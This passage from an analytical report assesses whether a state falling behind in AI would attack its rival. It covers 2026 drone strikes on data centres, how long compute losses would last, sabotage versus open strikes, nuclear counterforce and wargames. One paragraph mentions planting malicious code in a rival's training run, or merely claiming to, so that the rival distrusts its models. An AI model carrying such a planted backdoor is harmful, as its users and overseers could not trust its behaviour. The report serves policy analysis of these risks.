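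AI may also advance too quickly for these cases to be a guide. The shortest gap in the six cases was Egypt's, and it gave Israel 13 months to argue, find allies and buy weapons. Winter-Levy, in his interview with Rodriguez, says that windows of vulnerability open when an AI advantage grows faster than other states can adapt to it. If such an advantage took three months to develop, a government as divided as Israel's in 1955 might still be arguing when the chance to attack had passed. It might also act in panic, without the cabinet debate that delayed Israel's attack.

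Battleships and bombs have only military uses, but businesses, hospitals and laboratories also use AI. Destroying Osiraq did little damage to the Iraqi economy, whereas an attack that crippled American AI would harm companies and patients in many countries, perhaps including the attacker's own. This should make B more hesitant to attack, but civilian status has not protected targets in the past. Osiraq was officially a civilian reactor, Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station, and in 2026 attackers struck commercial data centres.

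The largest difference between past cases and the present one is that the United States and China can destroy each other's cities. The nearest precedent is 1969, when the Soviet Union considered attacking China, then a much weaker nuclear power, and did not. In 1991 Iraq fired missiles at the reactor where Israel had made its nuclear weapons, and they missed by a long way. Iraq was already losing a war, and it could not have stopped a programme that had succeeded more than 20 years earlier.

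## Strikes on data centres: whether an attack could undo a software lead

Israel's 1981 raid destroyed the one building that Iraq's most obvious route to a bomb depended on. Advanced AI also depends on a small number of large buildings, so B might hope to undo A's software lead by destroying them. Iran and Ukraine both attacked data centres in 2026, but they were already at war for other reasons, and neither was trying to end another country's lead in AI.

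### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A drone strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it too. These were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region suffered outages (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

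Services recovered much faster than buildings. AWS advised customers to restore their work from backups in other regions, and by September most had done so. But Iran kept attacking, and by the end of April the whole of AWS's Bahrain operation was offline. *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (w.media, 2026) reports that Iran claimed in July to have destroyed the Bahrain site with missiles, but that AWS's public status page did not confirm this. On 15 September AWS said that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. It was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next report on Bahrain in early 2027.

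Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these buildings. It suggests that Iran also wanted to scare off investors and disrupt daily life in the Gulf. Nobody has said publicly whether any military computing stopped.

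The UAE is now considering underground data centres, and OpenAI still has not signed a lease for its share of a planned five-gigawatt campus there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Amazon did not cut its worldwide plans, which include investing $220 billion in 2026.

The strikes show that cheap drones can put large commercial data centres out of use for more than half a year. They are much weaker evidence on whether B could undo A's lead, because the buildings belonged to a public cloud with spare capacity elsewhere for its customers and were in small countries within easy reach of Iran. American laboratories evidently lost little, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five weeks after the first attack.

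### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

In October Ukraine hit targets more like those B would choose. Its drones struck three data centres that housed the AI supercomputers of Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. One attack started a fire and stopped all work at a site with two of the supercomputers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026).

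A week later, computing specialists thought fire and smoke had probably damaged all three supercomputers. They expected cleaning to take months and said replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years (Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026)). Yandex then announced on 26 October that all three were unharmed, that it had moved them to safer places and that they would resume training language models (The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026)).

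Yandex has a reason to play down the damage, but if its account is right, Ukraine wrecked the buildings without destroying the chips, which Russia would find hardest to replace. The machines were still offline when Yandex made its announcement, so the attack interrupted their work. Moving one of the largest training clusters to another building would be much harder, because these clusters contain more than 100,000 chips and few empty buildings have enough power for them.

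### What an attack can and cannot destroy

A's software lead consists of chips, the power to run them, trained models, research knowledge and staff. An attack on data centres would affect each differently.

| Part of the lead | Effect of an attack on data centres | What the damage depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Destroys some of them | How many survive or stand elsewhere, and whether new ones keep arriving |
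| Power supply | Delays A | How long new electrical equipment takes to arrive |
| Trained models | Leaves them intact if A has other copies | Whether A has enough chips left to run them |
| Research knowledge | Leaves nearly all of it intact | How widely A's laboratories share and store it |
| Staff | Leaves nearly all of them unharmed | Whether B also attacks people |

AWS customers lost data they had kept in only one place, while those with copies elsewhere could carry on. A laboratory can protect a finished model in the same way, but every extra copy is one more that B might steal. A laboratory that keeps few copies of its best model for fear of theft could therefore be easier to set back by force.

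Research knowledge is harder to destroy because researchers remember which methods worked. They could retrain a lost model more cheaply than the first time because they would not repeat the failed experiments. IAPS lists the assassination of leading researchers among the steps a rival might take. That could slow a laboratory, but several American companies have models of similar quality, so no small group of people holds the whole lead.

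A surviving model still needs chips to run on. In the opening example, A's models do a year's research in a month. If research speed were proportional to compute, A could lose half its compute and still do research at six times the old pace. B would have to destroy about 92% of A's compute to bring research back to the old pace. The true figure could be higher, because a laboratory that lost half its chips would drop its least promising experiments first.

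### How long the damage would last

The best argument for attacking is that A could not quickly replace what it lost. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, says planned "megacampuses" concentrate enormous economic and military value in a few fixed sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that large training clusters are costly and slow to rebuild. Delivery times for electrical transformers alone have stretched from under a year to more than four years, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*.

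But A would also have more chips on order. Suppose its compute doubles every year and deliveries continue after the attack as planned. In the first year A receives as many chips as it had just before the attack, and in the second year twice as many. The table shows how far A's compute falls short of what it would have been without the attack.

| Share of A's compute destroyed | Delay at once | Delay after one year | Delay after two years |
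|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 12 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Three quarters | 24 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Nine tenths | 40 months | 10 months | 4 months |

Even a very destructive attack has a fairly small effect after two years, because new chip deliveries soon exceed everything A lost. This case is favourable to A, because it assumes that A has buildings and power for the new chips and that B does not attack again. If the chips had to sit in a warehouse for a year, the delay would be much longer. An interruption in the chip supply would also last longer than the loss of data centres, because chip plants take longer to build.

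A could also move chips from customers to research. If its laboratories use a quarter of the country's AI chips for research and the rest serve the public, A could lose half its chips and continue research at full speed by reducing service to businesses and hospitals. This would be easiest if the government took control of private data centres, which an attack would make more likely.

In the earlier bargaining example, attacking was worthwhile for B only if victory delayed A by at least five years. One round of strikes on data centres would probably cause a much shorter delay. B might therefore have to keep attacking, as Israel and the United States did in Iran, and later attacks would meet better defences. A could spread training over many distant sites, build underground or hide some of its computers. Russia began to consider such measures within weeks of the strikes on Yandex. Its state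 telecoms company raised with a mining company the possibility of putting data centres underground, according to Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026).

These defences would take time as well as money, and IAPS notes that protecting or scattering AI projects could give a rival time to catch up. Brookings adds that reinforced buildings and air defences may not reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones. But an attack could also make A more determined, as the 1981 raid seems to have made Iraq. A's government could give AI laboratories priority for chips and electricity, and A might end up building faster than it would have in peace.

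### Early and late attacks

An attack on data centres achieves less as the conversion lag goes on. If B strikes while A's most important model is still in training, B can stop the training and deprive A of the chips needed to resume. Laboratories save copies of an unfinished model during training, so A would lose only the work done since the last copy stored elsewhere. A might still wait many months for enough computers to continue.

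By June in the example, A's best models have finished training. An attack on its data centres would then slow the models' research and weapons design, but A would keep the models. Two or three years later, A's factories would already have the designs for its new weapons, so losing data centres would do little to stop production. B would have to attack the factories or the armed forces instead.

This weakens B's case for waiting until the last year of the lag, which rested on the bargaining model's assumption that victory was worth the same in any year. If B can realistically win only by destroying compute, waiting reduces what it can win, so it has a reason to attack earlier. It would then have to act when it knew least about how dangerous A's lead would become.

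### Cyberattack, sabotage or open attack

B could start with something less severe than a missile strike. IAPS ranks a rival's options, from least to most severe, as cyberattacks, unacknowledged sabotage, open missile strikes and nuclear weapons. The estimates of delay below are rough and assume that B attacks once.

| Method | Likely delay to A | Risk of escalation | Main difficulty for B |
|---|---|---|---|
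| Cyberattack | Days to months | Lowest, since states already hack one another routinely | A repairs the damage and closes the way in |
| Deniable sabotage | Weeks to months at each site | Moderate, and high if A identifies B | Reaching enough sites without being caught |
| Open strikes | Months to perhaps two years | Very high | Surviving A's response |

A cyberattack might cause a longer delay, without damaging any chips, if it made A distrust its own models. IAPS suggests that a rival could plant malicious code in a training run, or merely claim to have done so. A might then hesitate to use the resulting model in weapons or command systems until it had checked it for flaws, even if there were none.

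B's choice between sabotage and open attack depends on how it weighs delaying A against the risk of war. Suppose a major war would harm B as much as delaying A by 20 years would help it. Sabotage that delayed A by six months would then be worth the risk only if its chance of leading to war were below 2.5%. For an open attack that delayed A by two years, the threshold would be 10%. The chance of war after a missile strike on the American or Chinese mainland would surely be much higher than that, so B would probably prefer several small delays to one large one. But B might misjudge how much sabotage A would tolerate, especially after the first few attempts had gone unpunished. The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them has the same problem.

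A data centre's location also affects the risk. The Modern War Institute expects most American and Chinese sites to be inside those countries' own borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Sites abroad have less protection, because B could hit a cluster in a third country without striking A's homeland, and might hope for a milder response. American companies that build in the Gulf to get cheap energy are therefore giving a rival an easier first step towards war. Neither of the 2026 cases shows how A would respond, because the two sides in each were already fighting.

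### What a rival can see

Satellite images, planning documents and chip companies' sales figures should give B a fair idea of A's total compute. The largest data centres cover huge areas, take a year or more to build and use as much electricity as a city. How A uses that compute is much less clear. RUSI points out that cloud companies do not publish where they run each customer's work and can move it between regions. From outside, a data centre running a model for customers may look the same as one training a new model.

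Satellite pictures don't show improvements in algorithms. Suppose A and B have equal numbers of chips, and A discovers a method that gets four times as much from each one. A would then have the equivalent of four times B's compute, but the two countries would still look equal in satellite pictures. Conversely, if A doubled its data centres because its chatbots were popular, B might think that A was rushing towards superintelligence.

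Spies could correct some of these errors. IAPS expects China to follow American AI projects closely, and doubts that American laboratories are secure enough to prevent it. It considers a sudden jump in capability unlikely because progress has been fairly steady, but accepts that a large algorithmic breakthrough could surprise China. Even good intelligence would not show Beijing what a new model would mean for the military balance. IAPS observes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. They could have accurate reports about an American model and still fail to see it as a threat.

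The parts of A's lead that an attack can damage are therefore easier for B to see than the parts that would survive. If A scattered or buried its computers to protect them, it could make an attack more likely, because B would see much less of them and might attack on suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's model.

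## Technical assessments of nuclear retaliation

If B attacked A's data centres, A could still retaliate with the nuclear weapons it had before it gained its software lead, so even a successful attack could be suicidal for B.

B's own arsenal also gives it less reason to attack. If B could still destroy several of A's cities after the worst nuclear attack A could make, A could not safely invade B or overthrow its government, however good A's drones became. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. For example, Sam Winter-Levy told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic weight, yet have little power to coerce it on matters it cares about.

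A's arsenal should protect A throughout the conversion lag, but B may doubt that its own arsenal will still work when the lag ends. If B expects to lose its ability to retaliate, it has the most to fear from waiting, even though attacking would still expose it to retaliation from A's full arsenal. Specialists disagree about whether a state in B's position should expect that loss.

### Six requirements for a disarming strike

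A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they are used. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker must achieve together. He argues that no state has been able to do this because the equipment is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. The table shows how he thinks AI could help and what A would have to build first.

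| Requirement | How AI might help | What A would have to build |
|---|---|---|
| Stop B from launching when it detects incoming missiles | Confuse B's warning systems; design faster missiles | Missiles that fly low and fast from nearby submarines |
| Find and destroy B's submarines | Detect wakes by radar and hulls by laser, from orbit | Large satellite networks and many underwater drones |
| Find and destroy B's truck-mounted missiles | Sort through radar images quickly | The same satellites |
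| Destroy every missile silo | Improve guidance | Fast, very accurate missiles |
| Shoot down whatever B still launches | Make interceptors cheaper | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Improve accuracy so that small warheads are enough | New guidance and low-yield warheads |

Software alone could help with the first and third requirements, by interfering with B's warning computers or by analyzing images that A already collects. The rest of the plan depends on large numbers of satellites, missiles, interceptors or drones, so the conversion lag fully applies to it.

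*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's longer study, proposes a missile defence with about 100,000 interceptors in space and thousands more on the ground. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to defend the whole country, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival. But he considers missile defence essential to the plan and estimates that it would take three to five years, so his two-year minimum looks too short.

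Even five years would require extraordinary growth in production. If A started making space interceptors at the rate Lockheed Martin now makes Patriots, about 650 a year, and doubled its output every year, it would not have 100,000 until the eighth year. Pimpale himself thinks AI would help more with designing a cheap interceptor than with making hundreds of thousands of them, because much manufacturing knowledge is unwritten.

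### What cheaper interceptors would change

Pimpale bases much of his case on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. Suppose country B can build another nuclear missile for $1 million and country A needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. A then spends $10 for every dollar B spends, so B can easily stay ahead. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while B still paid $1 million for a missile, A would spend ten cents for every dollar B spends.

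Pimpale's example, however, assumes a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's price, from $10 million to $100,000, while Pimpale's forecast for the mid-2030s is a tenfold cut. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even then, A would spend more than B if it had to fire two or three interceptors at each missile, or if B added decoys, which are often much cheaper than interceptors. If A were much richer than B, it might accept those terms, but they are far less favourable than in Pimpale's example.

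His own evidence also suggests that a tenfold cut would be hard. Research and office work make up 49% to 69% of spending at two American rocket companies whose accounts he examined. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to make building and launching rockets three to five times cheaper.

Pimpale gives one reason to think it could. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers engineering and testing, spread over a small number of units. But large orders would lower that price even without AI, and B could get some of the same savings by ordering missiles in bulk.

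Winter-Levy mentioned a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American missile shield that might stop North Korea's arsenal but certainly not Russia's. A tenfold fall in prices would reduce that to $350 billion, which the United States could afford, but the shield would still be too small for a war with China or Russia.

Pimpale expected that in the early 2030s AI would handle software tasks lasting several days. That may be too late, since the best models of late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His dates for hardware may be too early, because it would still take years to produce.

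### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean is full of noise, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. A single submarine that escapes detection could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Pimpale suggests searching for submarines from above. In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that satellite radar can detect, and some lasers can detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Both methods give only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarines. Winter-Levy thinks A would need an enormous number of drones, because most have little endurance and can send covert messages only over short distances. Some would also have to work in waters that B patrols.

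B has cheap ways to make the search harder. It could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jam A's sensors or keep its submarines close to home. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that states could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China, where enemy vessels can't follow. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

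History partly supports Pimpale. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. A lagging state can therefore lose some of its protection for years without noticing. Even then, as Winter-Levy says, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

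AI is better suited to finding truck-mounted missiles, because the task is to recognise a known object in many images. B can respond by using netting, tunnels and dummy trucks, and by moving the missiles at night. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who was interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, notes that many of these measures need no advanced technology. Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that AI will help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine", which would produce deception faster than the searcher could see through it.

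Much of this disagreement is about when A would strike. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible, because Russia and China then keep their mobile missiles in garrisons and only a few submarines at sea. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly describe a defender that is already hiding its forces. Both can be right, and B can move from the first case to the second by sending its mobile missiles out of their garrisons.

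### Command systems

The two sides differ less over cyberattacks. Pimpale thinks A probably could not simply take over B's command network, but might confuse or delay it. Winter-Levy also sees cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and thinks it might give the rest of an attack more time.

A few minutes would matter in an attack on B's silos and garrisons. Pimpale calculates that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, while B's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a launch. He guesses that killing the leaders first would add about ten minutes to the delay, though it would also kill the people who could surrender.

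A delay does much less to stop submarines at sea from retaliating, because their crews can wait. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, and the American command system has more than 150 separate parts, many of which duplicate one another. Fearon advises cutting vital systems off from outside networks. Pimpale doubts that this would be enough, because the Stuxnet worm reached computers with no outside connection, but he accepts that a defender who notices such an intrusion can fix the flaw.

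### How certain a leader would have to be

A would not have to destroy all of B's weapons if it could shoot down the rest. Suppose B has 500 warheads. The table gives the chance that none of them lands on A, assuming that each interception succeeds or fails independently.

| Share destroyed before launch | Warheads left | A stops 50% of those left | A stops 90% | A stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
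| 90% | 50 | Almost none | 0.5% | 61% |
| 98% | 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 99.6% | 2 | 25% | 81% | 98% |

If A destroyed 98% of B's arsenal in an attack and its defences then stopped 90% of the remainder, A would still probably lose at least one city. A's odds would be worse if a single trick, such as a new kind of decoy, could fool many interceptors at once.

People who study nuclear strategy disagree about which of these results a government would accept. Most academics think the loss of even a few cities would deter any sane leader, so A would need to be nearly certain of losing none. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. A technical assessment cannot settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on what the leaders want and fear.

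A's leaders could not know the odds in advance either, because they could not test the plan. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or thousands of weapons. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely for this reason, and because he sees few situations in which a government would find it worth the risk.

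Pimpale thinks greater accuracy could make leaders less reluctant to strike, because small warheads might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That comparison leaves out retaliation. If the strike failed, B's surviving missiles would be aimed at cities, and A's accuracy would not limit the deaths they caused.

A might also benefit without striking, because B might give in to A's threats if it became convinced that it could no longer retaliate. But B would have reason to resist as long as A doubted that a strike would work, and A could remove that doubt only by striking.

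Patell and Guest cite a then-unpublished manuscript by Coates that finds a decisive strategic advantage unlikely for technical reasons. A would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level, which requires several demanding conditions to hold at once. Pimpale agrees that his plan needs three successes together: A must delay B's launch, find most of the forces that could survive, and intercept the rest. If these were independent and each had an even chance, the plan would have one chance in eight, but all three rely heavily on the same fall in costs, so A might well achieve all of them or none.

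The largest disagreement is about speed. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that technology has so far advanced slowly enough for threatened states to protect their arsenals, and that superintelligence would not leave them time to do so. Winter-Levy points out that B's warning time would depend on how A gained its advantage. If A built satellites and interceptors, B would have years of visible warning. If A instead got better at analyzing existing images, B might get no warning, because A could suddenly learn to find B's trucks without launching anything.

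### What the rival can do without attacking

B can build more weapons. Each extra silo, truck or submarine gives A another target to destroy, and B already knows how to build them. The Soviet Union responded to American missile-defence plans in the 1980s by adding warheads. Pimpale expects this approach to work in the early years, until A's production becomes so cheap that B cannot afford to keep up. On his timetable, B could probably preserve its second-strike capability for much of the conversion lag, though at growing expense.

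Raising the alert level is quicker. Sending missile trucks onto the roads and more submarines to sea would spoil a surprise attack without any new technology. B could also adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing as soon as its sensors detect an attack, so that its silos are empty when A's warheads arrive. It could also let local commanders launch if they lose contact with the capital.

If A's missile defences became very good, B could deliver bombs in other ways. Fearon suggests smuggling them into A's territory or hiding them on the seabed, and notes that Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. Pimpale doubts that Poseidon would be hard to stop, since it can reach only coastal targets and A could guard ports with sonar and ordinary torpedoes. A bomb already hidden in a city would be much harder to find, but its discovery could cause the war it was meant to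 deter.

Pimpale also considers doomsday weapons, such as bombs that B would explode on its own soil to spread radioactive fallout around the world. Only a desperate government would rely on them, since every other country would have reason to oppose them and Pimpale expects them to kill far more people in B than in A.

### Danger before anything is finished

These responses could make nuclear war more likely years before A has a working missile shield. According to Lawfare, states afraid of losing their deterrent will turn to high-risk strategies to keep it. Trucks that drive faster to avoid detection have more accidents. Officers with authority to launch can misuse it, and submarines that communicate less to stay hidden are harder to call back.

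Launch on warning is probably the most dangerous. If B had one serious false alarm every two years, and each had a 1% chance of causing a launch, the risk of accidental nuclear war over a six-year lag would be about 3%. If A's spying in B's networks doubled the number of alarms, and shorter decision times doubled the chance that each one caused a launch, the risk would rise to about 11%. This risk would exist even if neither government wanted war and A's shield could never have worked.

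Weapons that A builds for other purposes could add to B's fear. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a combination of sensors, AI and accurate conventional missiles may put mobile nuclear forces at risk without a nuclear attack. A might want such missiles to stop an invasion of an ally, but B would have to consider whether they could also hit its mobile nuclear forces.

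B would be tempted to destroy a half-built satellite network, because doing so would kill nobody on the ground and could protect B's submarines and trucks for years. But it would also keep A from seeing some of what B was doing, so A might think a nuclear attack had begun. Lalwani thinks B is less likely to attack satellites in peacetime than in a crisis, when A would be most inclined to draw that conclusion.

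Fearon also expects more danger from a crisis than from a planned attack, because each side may fear that the other is about to strike. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, shares Karl Mueller's worry that a state could attack merely because it believes a disarming strike is coming, and warns that it could feel an "imperative to strike first".

### How far nuclear weapons lower the chance of attack

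Suppose B considers a nuclear war twice as bad as domination by A, and expects an attack on A's data centres to halve the chance of domination. If the attack has a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, B gains by attacking only if it thinks domination is more than 40% likely. If the chance of nuclear war is 25% or more, B never gains. But if B convinces itself that the chance of nuclear war is only 2%, it would attack once domination seemed more than 8% likely.

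A secure second strike lets B put a low probability on being dominated by A, and A's own arsenal means that attacking A would carry a high risk of nuclear war. Together these should make a large, open attack on A's homeland very unlikely for most of the lag, because A would need years to build its satellites and interceptors, while B could move its missile trucks out of their garrisons the same day.

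This protection would fail if B's leaders believed that their arsenal was about to become useless, that A would exploit this, and that they could attack without starting a nuclear war. A false report about A's laboratories could convince them that their arsenal was about to become useless as easily as a real breakthrough could. If A had not responded to small acts of sabotage, they could also come to believe that an attack would not start a nuclear war.

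Nuclear weapons also do less to protect things that neither side would risk its cities for. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its forces are weaker. A would accept a very high risk to protect its own territory, but B might expect it to accept less for a data centre in the Gulf, a few satellites or even Taiwan's chip plants. If B attacked during the lag, it would probably start with targets like these.

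## Wargames, scenarios and expert estimates of the risk of attack

Researchers can't test by experiment how a nuclear power would respond to a rival's large lead in AI, so they have analysed what leaders would have to believe before they attacked, run wargames in which people play officials facing that choice, written scenarios of how a race might go, and estimated the probability of different outcomes. These methods all rely on judgement, and they are more useful for identifying which beliefs would lead to an attack than for estimating how likely one is.

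### Beliefs that would make an attack likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), two researchers at RAND, have studied the question most directly. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* applies the theory of preventive war to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its variables from the version that RAND published later that year. Leaders would consider what kind of shift in power to expect, how well each way of preventing it would work, and how much each would cost. They would also consider whether conflict with the rival was inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands that the rival would make once it was stronger. This question resembles B's doubt, in Patell and Guest's game, about whether A is restrained or aggressive.

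Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, though they think a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. Their working paper compared preventive wars. The abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still describes war as unlikely but compares "preventive attacks", which can include cyberattacks and sabotage that never grow into a war. The chance of some kind of attack could therefore be much higher than the chance of war.

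The risk is greater, in their view, if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and greater still if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. Leaders might then "roll the iron dice" if they believed the shift was irreversible, that it would put them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and that they could stop it by force without a general war. A government would need to hold all these beliefs at once, which is a good reason to expect restraint, but one belief may encourage the others. Leaders who are sure an enemy wants to destroy them have a strong motive to persuade themselves that a limited strike would work.

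Clark concludes from the study that the better officials explain to their leaders how powerful AI could become, the more likely those leaders are to hold the beliefs that would justify an attack. Many researchers already hold such beliefs. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. If heads of government came to agree, the chance of war might no longer be low.

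According to Clark, slow diffusion reduces the danger because leaders who see AI spreading gradually through the economy and the armed forces feel they have time to catch up. AI that improved itself and quickly changed the military balance would have the opposite effect. His summary leaves out the case where research advances quickly but weapons arrive slowly. A government in B's position would then have reasons both to panic and to wait, and it is hard to tell from the four variables which it would do.

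### People playing officials

RAND has also run a series of exercises, Day After AGI, in which participants advise the American president during a crisis and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its model has passed a threshold the company considers AGI. The United States might be about to fall behind in the first turn and is probably ahead in the second.

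Participants first had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true. They could not be sure of either, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. Many favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and some saw a chance to help laboratories by giving them access to secret government data.

Participants disagreed about riskier measures. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they took options that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

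This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding about lasting first-mover advantages, but both pieces of work come from RAND, and the scenario more or less forced participants to discuss the point. All the participants advised the American side, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would react to the news in the second turn, the moment closest to B's choice. The price of the Chinese programme would also look less extraordinary to officials today, since Amazon alone plans to invest more than $200 billion in 2026.

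Another game, Intelligence Rising, does let people play the side that is losing. It usually has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

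That is the most direct evidence that people in B's position might attack, but it is weak. "Sometimes" could mean one game in three or one in 30. The developers designed the game partly to make players more aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which may put such outcomes in their minds. The players also risk nothing, so a team that is behind in the last round has little reason not to gamble, whereas a real government would face the consequences and its leaders might be killed. Such games are more useful for revealing options that analysts have overlooked than for measuring how often leaders would choose them.

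### Stories about a lagging China

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and DeepCent is around six months behind. Some Communist Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to end the West's advantage in chips.

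China's leaders turn to theft instead. Their spies think they can steal a model from OpenBrain perhaps only once, because the company will tighten its security afterwards. The leaders can steal the current model, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal the next model.

This is B's timing problem with theft in place of war. Theft kills nobody, and it moves the thief forward instead of only holding the leader back, as an attack on data centres would. In the story, the United States is in the lead and is the first to try sabotage. Its president retaliates for the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has cut its main computers off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

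Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they call much of it guesswork. A story written this way can be plausible at every step and still unlikely as a whole. If it has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, discusses this choice in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. If everybody realises that the United States will reach superintelligence three months before China, he writes, China may for a time consider whether to "lie down and die" or do something dramatic, such as striking American data centres. In the best case, he thinks, the danger would give the two countries an opportunity to make a deal. They would have little time to negotiate one in three months.

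*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) includes the same choice in a general model. It assumes that no international agreement stops the development of dangerous AI, so the superpowers race. The race can end with one superpower dominating the world, with AI escaping human control, or with an attack by a superpower that is about to lose. An attack becomes likely if AI progress is easy to predict or if the leader fails to hide its programme, because the laggards then realise they have "one last chance" to avoid permanent defeat.

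In the 2025 model, secrecy protects the leader. Debs and Monteiro reached nearly the opposite result, because their lagging state may attack on suspicion when it cannot see what its rival is doing. The results differ because the laggards in the 2025 model attack once defeat has become obvious, while a real government would probably have to act without being sure. Hiding the programme might therefore keep rivals from seeing that they are losing, but also give them a reason to attack on suspicion.

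The model's conclusion also depends heavily on its premises. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that access to the best AI overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes, that the leader's advantage can only grow once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in research, and that this advantage can become overwhelming military power. If B must choose between certain ruin and a war it might survive, war looks reasonable. But the records of missile and chip production suggest that A would need years to build what B fears, and B could spend those years copying A's models, arming itself or negotiating. The model leaves little room for these choices because it moves so quickly from better AI to overwhelming force.

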